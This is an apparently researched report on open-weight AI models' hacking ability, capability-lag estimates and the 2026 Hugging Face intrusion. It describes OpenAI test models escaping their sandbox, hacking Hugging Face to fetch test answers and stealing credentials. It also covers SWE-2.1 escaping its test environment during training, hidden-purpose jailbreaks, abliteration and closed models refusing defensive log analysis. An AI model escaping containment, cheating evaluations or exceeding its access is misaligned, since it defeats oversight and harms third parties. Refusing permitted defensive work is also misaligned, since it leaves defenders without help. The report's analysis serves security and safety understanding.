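CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals, and used the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. The model also resisted all 31 public attacks that hide instructions in an email, calendar entry or document to take control of an agent.

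GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, even over as many as 300 messages. The tasks stated no criminal purpose, and professional security testers also build such attacks. The model's training seems to have made its refusals depend more on openly malicious wording than on the danger of the work. Refusing every such task would make it much less useful to defenders. Hugging Face later used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

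GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, but far more than the US models. CAISI measured only whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI treats all these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and an attacker could also alter the weights. One such method, abliteration, finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and removes it. Researchers used a similar method to remove directions linked to misalignment from Qwen models.

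CAISI measured the hacking ability of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their usual filters, but an attacker with an ordinary account has to get past those filters and avoid a ban. For that attacker, GLM-5.2 may be more useful for some jobs, even though it is weaker. Its lag in measured ability therefore probably overstates its lag in usefulness to attackers.

### Interest among criminals

Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that about a week after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. Some had persuaded the model to explain how to get around its own restrictions. Others had claimed to be protecting a company from password-guessing attacks.

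These reports are compatible with CAISI's finding that public jailbreaks worked poorly, because CAISI tested the jailbreaks on requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, while the hackers hid theirs. The hackers' success fits the ExploitBench result, in which GLM-5.2 helped with offensive work when no malicious purpose was stated.

Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said GLM-5.2 also appeals to criminals because they can use it to build their own phishing and fraud tools, instead of buying specialised malicious models, jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys from one another as they have been doing.

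Baker cautioned that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found so far was not very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI to greatly expand their operations.

### The tests of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were public. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

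Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack six and seven times out of ten.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report, so a difference of two or three points on this test means little, but the gap to the US models is much too large to dismiss. The US models were able to run arbitrary code through an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

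The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. The test scores cannot confirm this, but it is plausible because closed services try to block requests for working attacks, which would leave a student model few examples to learn from.

The next model, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than before.

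*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks.

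### How the estimates of the lag fit together

Other groups have estimated the lag in hacking with different methods. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* summarises a study that rated tasks by how long they take human experts and estimated a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index of hacking ability to estimate the lag of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

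| Source | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking tests | 6–10 |
| Study in 4o4-ai | GLM-5 | Time human experts need | 5.7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking scale | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | almost 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 |
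| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | about 4–5 |

The last figure is the time from June, when Mythos 5 appeared, to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI says only that the gap has "broadly held".

Epoch AI's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag is at the upper end of AISI's range for GLM-5.2. This does not show that open-weight models fell further behind between July and October, because the model and the tests both changed. AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 also put the lag almost three months apart, a difference as large as the apparent increase.

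Measuring a lag in months is also imprecise when closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 in February and another scores 70 in April. An open-weight model that scores 40 in June is four months behind. If the next open-weight model scores 65 in September, it has made up most of the jump, but no closed model has that score. Its lag is seven months if it is matched to the February model and five if it is matched to the April model.

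AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever measured when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026. In June, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on the short tasks, yet Mythos Preview earned more than two and a half times as much credit as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. A model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be much less capable.

Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, thinks GLM-5.3 has made that jump. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model was strong at building complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. This is compatible with Epoch AI's slightly longer lag, because models with a similar kind of ability can still have different scores.

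AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, because defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. In July it would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. With a lag of four to seven months, they would have matched it between August and November, and by November the weights of a model comparable to Mythos 5 were public. Two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since broken into the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

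## The Hugging Face intrusion and the use of an open model in defence

AI agents began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July 2026. Within about a week, the company was using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to work out what the agents had done, because the closed models it tried first had refused much of the work.

### A test that reached another company

The attack began inside OpenAI, which was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses on its public products. The test machines could install software packages through an internal server but had no direct internet access.

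OpenAI (2026) says a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, found an unknown flaw in the package server's software and reached a machine with internet access. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Agents had also looked up answers during SWE-bench Pro, but those answers were already public.

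At Hugging Face, the agents used a malicious dataset to run code on a data-processing machine. They then collected credentials, such as access keys, and moved into other internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they tampered with the public models.

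*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agents only simulated destructive commands to cloud services.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents, without knowing whose they are |
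| 19 July | OpenAI discovers the attack on its package server and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learns that it already has |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish their own analysis |

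OpenAI's 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally is true only in a narrow sense. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI realised that its escaped models and the Hugging Face breach were the same incident only when Hugging Face replied on 20 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments. The outside analysis by METR and Redwood does not settle how OpenAI handled those signs, because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

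### Why the closed models refused

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. The team then had to work out which machines the agents had reached and which credentials they had taken, using a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

The defenders first sent the attack log to closed models through commercial APIs. The requests contained large numbers of real attack commands and a lot of harmful code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. An attacker might submit the same code to find out why it had failed, so a provider cannot tell from the text alone whether a user is attacking or defending.

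Hugging Face did not name the models at first. In a later report, it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work". Even a partial refusal is a serious problem for investigators, because safeguards are likely to block the most dangerous parts of a log, which may also be the most important.

In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), written before that report, Willison found it infuriating that the victim of an OpenAI model could not get help from OpenAI's models. The models named as refusing were Anthropic's, which weakens the irony, but the practical problem is the same.

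### What GLM-5.2 contributed

The team ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and had agents go through the whole log. The agents produced a timeline, a list of the credentials involved and traces that would help identify the attack elsewhere. They also separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Speed matters because an attacker can use stolen credentials until someone revokes them.

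Some press reports credited GLM-5.2 with a larger role than Hugging Face did. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, writes that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese model. The company's disclosure mentions using GLM-5.2 only for the analysis after detection.

The analysis did not reveal who was behind the attack. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), chief executive Clem Delangue said he believed the company had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" got involved. OpenAI announced the next day that the attack came from its own test.

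GLM-5.2 was probably much weaker at hacking than the models it was investigating, since CAISI had placed it level with a closed model from February. But reconstructing an attack from a full log is easier than inventing one, so GLM-5.2's success at this is little evidence that it could stop such an attack in progress.

Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's systems. Sending the log to a hosted model would have put copies of those credentials on another company's computers, perhaps before anyone had revoked them. Hugging Face also did not yet know who had attacked it, and the attacker turned out to be a company that sells access to hosted models.

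These two advantages have different causes. GLM-5.2 answered because of how Z.ai had trained it, so it might also have answered through an API. The data stayed private because Hugging Face ran the model itself. A closed model without the refusals would have answered too, but it would not have kept the data private.

### Do safeguards hurt defenders?

Many people saw the case as proof that safeguards on closed models hinder defenders rather than attackers. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told TechRadar (*In a twist of irony a Chinese open source GLM 5.2*) that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". In *The safety penalty*, a post for the security research group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) writes that when a model refuses to explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand and may not have time during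 an attack. Bianco adds that having to switch models delayed Hugging Face's response.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Andrew Ng quotes him with approval in *When guardrails go wrong* and argues that developers should worry less about making a model safe, because a tool's effects depend more on how people use it.

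Sacks' claim is a marginal-risk argument, and it works for some tasks but not others. If attackers can already download a model that explains malware well, blocking that help in a closed model protects few people and slows defenders down. But Mythos Preview was far better than GLM-5.2 at building attacks, so removing its safeguards would give attackers a capability they could not yet download. The case is therefore a good reason to relax refusals for analysing attacks, but a much weaker reason to relax them for building new ones.

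Hugging Face wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and said it was sending its feedback to the providers. It advised choosing a capable model that can run on one's own machines and checking it before an incident happens. Bianco similarly recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback.

### Approved access for security teams

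Developers of closed models can also relax safeguards for users they have vetted. OpenAI launched a programme to do this, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, five months before the intrusion. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the programme began with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited scheme for partners. OpenAI then expanded it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, who could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can check compiled programs for malware without their source code.

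OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits even approved users from, among other things, stealing data, making or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised testing. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access should reach many defenders but grow with trust and checks.

Giving approved teams access answers the main complaint better than removing safeguards for everyone would. The provider knows who is asking, can watch for abuse and can withdraw access, and defenders get models stronger than GLM-5.2. But a team has to be approved before it needs help, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme only after the attack. Earlier approval would have given Hugging Face another model to try, though it would not have changed how Anthropic's models responded.

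Approved access leaves other problems unsolved. The log and its credentials would still have gone to an outside company. Criminals can steal approved accounts, which would be more useful to them than ordinary ones because the model would refuse fewer requests. The group linked to ShinyHunters stole an ordinary AI access key. Governments can also interrupt access. In June, the Trump administration had used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak.

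Security researcher Joshua Saxe had proposed a broader version a week before the attack. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he argues that developers should make strong hacking abilities widely available in closed models and rely on monitoring to catch abuse. He expects attackers to avoid monitored services, but Anthropic's many bans suggest that plenty use them anyway. Anthropic's monitoring also caught the Claude Code espionage campaign only after some break-ins. Saxe wants US companies to release more open weights as well.

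### Attackers who adapt faster

Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI disputes that open models favour defenders. Delangue had said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Papadatos calls that claim overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He thinks the industry should not release dangerous abilities openly at all.

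If criminals start using a new open model one week after its release, and a hospital takes three months to install the defences it needs, the hospital is exposed for about twelve weeks, however good those defences are. Unlike a hospital, Hugging Face hosts open-weight models as its business, and Bianco doubts that most organisations could have switched models at short notice as it did.

The hospital can hire a security company to run the model. This shortens the delay but does not remove it, because the hospital still has to install fixes on old equipment that it cannot easily switch off.

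The same lack of refusals helps attackers. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the test. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios in June that GLM-5.2 could help intruders tailor an attack to the system they had broken into. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports an attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source agents. "Open-source" may describe the software that runs the agents and not the model, so the attack may not have involved an open-weight model.

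Papadatos's objection applies most strongly to the release of a model that gives attackers a new ability, but GLM-5.2 was already public when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Refusing to use the model would have slowed the investigation without keeping criminals from using it.

### The limits of one case

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Delangue had opposed restrictions on them before the attack. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them, used the incident to promote an alliance for open security tools and has since bought Hugging Face. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that caused the trouble or refused to help, have interests too, since they sell access to closed models.

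OpenAI confirmed the attack, and SaferAI's trouble with Opus makes the refusals Hugging Face reported easy to believe. The time saved is less certain, because Hugging Face compared hours of AI analysis with the days such work usually takes, and its disclosure gives no error rate. The comparison suggests that a language model is faster than people working through a log by hand, but not that GLM-5.2 is better than a closed model used with approved access.

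The attack is a poor example of the usual imbalance between criminals and defenders, because the attacking models were closed and the company that built them had deliberately weakened their safeguards. No criminal had jailbroken them or downloaded their weights. Safety advocates see the case as a preview of what open models could do once they catch up with closed ones. That concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction about later models.

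The choice of model was only one factor in the outcome. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that researchers thought the intrusion was noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Hugging Face made mostly ordinary repairs, closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which would have been useful during this attack because it ran over a weekend.

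Hardware limits who could copy the defence. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). At 8 bits each, the weights alone take up 753 gigabytes, so holding them takes ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would be enough for a small company, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up about 377 gigabytes, so the four-computer setup is plausible, though it would probably be slow and perhaps less accurate.

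Researchers could answer several of these questions by giving the same log, with its credentials replaced, to GLM-5.2, a small open model, an ordinary closed model and a closed model with approved access. They could then compare how many stolen credentials each model found, how long it took and how often it refused. The results would show whether a small security team needs a model as large as the one Hugging Face used.

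## Kimi K3 and the size of the remaining gap

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July, about six weeks after GLM-5.2. Shen reported that K3 earned less than half the average score of the top US models on hacking tests. It came much closer on ordinary programming, though how close depends on who ran the tests.

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. For each token, it uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion parameters. Before Moonshot AI published the 104 billion figure, the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* had estimated it at 50 billion. Moonshot's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that the new design and better data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient in its use of computing power as K2, the company's July 2025 model.

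Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights stored at about 4 bits each, so the model fits into 1.56 terabytes. The weights alone would still fill twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, twice as many as GLM-5.2 needs at 8 bits. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users efficiently, because a host has to spread the experts over many chips and pass every token between them, which works better in a large group of chips with fast connections. Smaller set-ups can also run the model, and the copy of the model card on Dell's Hugging Face site (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*) lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips as compatible.

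Moonshot's licence lets people use, change and sell K3, but large hosting businesses need a separate agreement. Willison praises the company for consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than open source.

### Moonshot's scores and other people's

Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed the two strongest closed models on sale that month, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance. Its coding results look better. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of the nine coding tests in the model card, and beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on all nine. Five of the tests are below, with scores in per cent.

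| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 67.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 64.9 |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 (Moonshot's own) | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 69.0 |

Moonshot AI discloses that, for these figures, it usually ran K3 in its own scaffold, Kimi Code, and took many of the other scores from public leaderboards. On DeepSWE, the scaffold made little difference to K3's score, which was 67.3% in a neutral scaffold.

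The closed models' safeguards mattered more. On SWE-Marathon, 35% of Fable 5's tasks triggered a fallback to another model. On Moonshot's own test, which includes security tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks and scored 64.8% overall. If those refusals counted as zero, it averaged about 74% on the other 70 (64.8 × 80/70), slightly above K3's 72.9% on the full set. The higher figure is a better guide to how well the model can program, though the lower one is more useful to a customer who needs the refused tasks done.

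Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tested K3 at launch on FrontierCode, a private benchmark that grades whether a change is good enough to merge into a real project. According to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*, K3 scored 58.2%, above GPT-5.5 (56.7%) but below Opus 4.8 (59.6%), GPT-5.6 Sol (60.6%) and Fable 5 (64.9%). K3 had led Opus 4.8 and Sol in Moonshot's table, but it scored below both on this test. The differences are small, and Cognition has an interest in K3, which it offers to customers and now builds on.

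K3 also ranked first on Code Arena's web development leaderboard, where developers compare the results of two models without knowing which is which. Mozilla reports that K3 led in six of seven kinds of front-end work, the part of a website that users see. Voters can judge whether a page looks right and works, but untidy code can produce a good page, so this result doesn't conflict with K3's lower place on FrontierCode.

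### From July to December

In October Cognition made its test harder. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks for the new version, each spending over 40 hours per task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1. A solution that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and some requirements are unstated but ones a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should fix both.

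K3's score fell from 44.2% on the main set of version 1.1 to 17.7% on version 2.0. Opus 5.5, a newer closed model, fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. The ratio of Opus 5.5's odds to K3's grew from about 1.5 to nearly 4, although odds are a rough measure here because the scores give partial credit.

Other closed models fell almost as far as K3 did on the harder test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 47.5% to 26.3%, and Meta's Muse Wonder from 47.0% to 24.3%. GPT-6 Astra held up about as well as Opus 5.5, so the test mainly separated Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from the rest, rather than open models from closed ones.

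Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from 24 November, has scores for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1, and for SWE-2.1, a model that Cognition built on K3.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 | SWE-2.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 59.7% | 50.0% | 61.5% | 65.8% |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 70.2% | 71.0% | 61.3% | 77.4% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.9% | 41.3% | 43.8% | 47.3% |
| ProgramBench | 31.5% | 44.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% |
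| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 38.8% | 54.9% | 68.8% | 73.1% |

K3.1 was close to the closed models on command-line tasks and on questions about existing code, but far behind on the other three tests. The table leaves out the two strongest closed models of November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the full gap was probably larger than it shows.

Scores from different testers are hard to compare. Moonshot reported 77.8% for K3 on ProgramBench, while Cognition reports 31.5% for the newer K3.1 on a test of the same name. K3.1 is unlikely to be that much worse, so the two companies presumably scored the test differently.

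### Turning scores into time

A gap of ten points means little to someone who wants to know when an ability will become downloadable. Capability lag expresses the gap as time:

lag at release = date the open weights appeared − date a closed model first reached the same score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag at release using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts older and newer models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that level, went on sale.

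By 3 December the lag had grown by 29 days to 93, because 29 days had passed without a higher-scoring open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, whatever the closed developers do. It would still have been 93 days if they had released nothing after Fable 5.1, even though K3.1 Pro would have been level with the best closed model. In fact, Fable 5.2 had reached 368 by 3 December, 31 points above K3.1 Pro, so the lag should be reported alongside the score difference.

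By the same method, K3 was 95 days behind when it was released on 27 July, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 exactly 95 days earlier, on 23 April. Cognition's launch test also placed K3 just above GPT-5.5, so two quite different measures give similar results for K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a lag of 175 days, which puts it about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

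The length of the lag depends on the dates chosen. Raschka counts from the day the weights became public, but Moonshot began offering K3.1 Pro through its own service in October, and counting from then would give a shorter lag. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores privately before they put a model on sale, which would make the true lag longer.

The formula measures how old a closed model is when an open-weight model matches it. A company planning its defences would rather know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until it happens.

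### Why the estimates run from two months to ten

| Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on one index | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 on one index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of tests | About 8 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public tests | 4–6 months |
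| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Raschka's figure describes one unusually strong release. Epoch AI's figure should be higher because it averages over a longer period, including the months when the best open-weight model was getting old. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to achieve. At that pace, an open developer would need about eight months to close a gap that counts as a four-month lag.

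An index score is also an estimate with a margin of error. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, which is between the scores of two closed models from November 2025 and puts it about five months behind. But the interval around that score is 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, K2.6 would be roughly level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and at the high end it would match GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since the intervals for the closed models are lopsided in the same way and some of the error must be common to all of them. Still, a one-month difference between two estimates is too small to be meaningful.

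Mozilla uses the length of tasks instead of an index. METR measures how long a task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Opus 4.6 it is about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and that the length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag follows from these two numbers:

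lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

This method compares two smooth trends, so a single strong release affects it less than Raschka's. But the result depends heavily on the fitted doubling times. Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. With a doubling time of 5 months, they would need almost four years. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, which is a good reason not to use it as a forecast.

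The analysis of 17 benchmarks measures the lag at many score thresholds. At a threshold of 50% on a test, for example, the lag is the time between the first closed model passing 50% and the first open model doing so. The analysis assigns each lag to the date the open model passed the threshold. It leaves out thresholds that no open model has reached, because the length of those lags isn't yet known. By this measure, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, which is the opposite of what Mozilla's two doubling times imply.

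Besides contamination and tuning to public tests, the choice of host may widen the gap on private tests. People with private tasks often use another host rather than send them to a Chinese developer, and that host's mistakes in setting up the model can lower its score. CAISI avoids this problem by running the weights itself, and it still put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models (CAISI, 2026).

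The private tests are the better guide for choosing a model to work on one's own unpublished code, and they suggest that open models lag closed ones by closer to eight months than two. The shorter estimates come from mixed indexes and are more useful for tracking one developer's progress across releases.

### Many users, fewer finished products

Even so, open-weight models have many users. In August 2026 DeepSeek received more requests on the marketplace OpenRouter than any other developer, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

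OpenRouter's figures are skewed towards open models. People use OpenRouter to choose between models and hosts, while those who only want Claude or GPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenRouter cannot count that use. The figures show strong demand for open models among people who compare options, but they are weak evidence about the whole market.

Mozilla's survey of developers, run with the research company SlashData, found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Developers who use both have to choose which model to use for each job.

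Open models reached production (real use by customers or staff) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to tools rather than ability or money, and has some evidence. Only 17% of developers complained that open models performed too poorly. Larger companies were better than smaller ones at getting closed models into production but no better with open models, so a bigger budget did not seem to help with open models. The main difference between developers who had given up on open models and those still using them was that the first group complained more about the work of running them.

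Another possible reason for the 12 points is that open models are free to download, so developers may start more casual experiments with them that they never intend to finish. A fairer comparison would follow projects intended for production. Mozilla also campaigns for open technology, so it has a reason to prefer "tooling" over weak models as the explanation. Still, closed services do include things that companies would otherwise have to arrange themselves, such as security certification and promises not to keep customers' data.

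### Closed products on open weights

A company can also use an open-weight model without giving its customers the weights. Cognition has done this three times in 2026 with Moonshot's models, each time adding reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

The first was SWE-1.7, released in July. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that the extra training raised Kimi K2.7 Code's score on FrontierCode 1.1 from 30.1% to 42.3%. Because Moonshot had already trained K2.7 extensively with reinforcement learning, Pan and colleagues concluded that such training can improve models further than people had thought.

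SWE-2, built on K3, followed in September. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a smaller gain on FrontierCode 1.1, from 44.2% to 50.0%, which brought the model within a point of Fable 5.1 at 64% less cost. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench 4, a newer and harder test, where SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

SWE-2.1 was a much larger step. It scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, while K3 had scored 17.7%. Cognition designed both the test and the training, and Pan and colleagues had said both expressed the same principles of good software engineering, so some of the gain may be specific to Cognition's idea of good code. Results on other tests suggest most of the gain is real. SWE-2.1 did better than K3.1 on four of the five tests in the table above, but almost ten points worse on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

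The training also improved SWE-2.1's hacking. On ExploitBench, Cognition reports 36.1% for SWE-2 and 80.0% for SWE-2.1. Both started from K3, which had scored about 32% in the joint British and US tests before its release. Four months of work by Cognition had therefore taken K3 past the 76.2% that the top US models averaged in July, though the test conditions may have differed. During training, the model found new ways out of its closed test environment four times, and an alarm alerted the researchers each time. OpenAI had tried to anticipate the effects of this kind of further training by testing it on gpt-oss, where it barely improved the model's hacking. The SWE-2.1 results suggest that the gpt-oss finding may not apply to every model.

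SWE-2.1 has safeguards that block the most harmful hacking requests, and Cognition is putting a version with looser safeguards in its own security product. Cognition can enforce these limits because customers use the model through its products. LLM Reference's directory entry *SWE-2* (2026) lists SWE-2 as proprietary, with no released weights, so it is as closed to customers and researchers as Codex was.

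Cognition has explained why it is holding back the weights of a smaller model, SWE-2 Flash. It built the model on Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes further training on a few trillion tokens of articles, code and other text, followed by reinforcement learning, which together raised the FrontierCode 2.0 score from 3.2% to 24.0%. Cognition promotes the result as "fully American". It acknowledges that governments and companies want to run such models on their own machines, but it plans to share the weights only with trusted partners and researchers because it also trained the model for security work.

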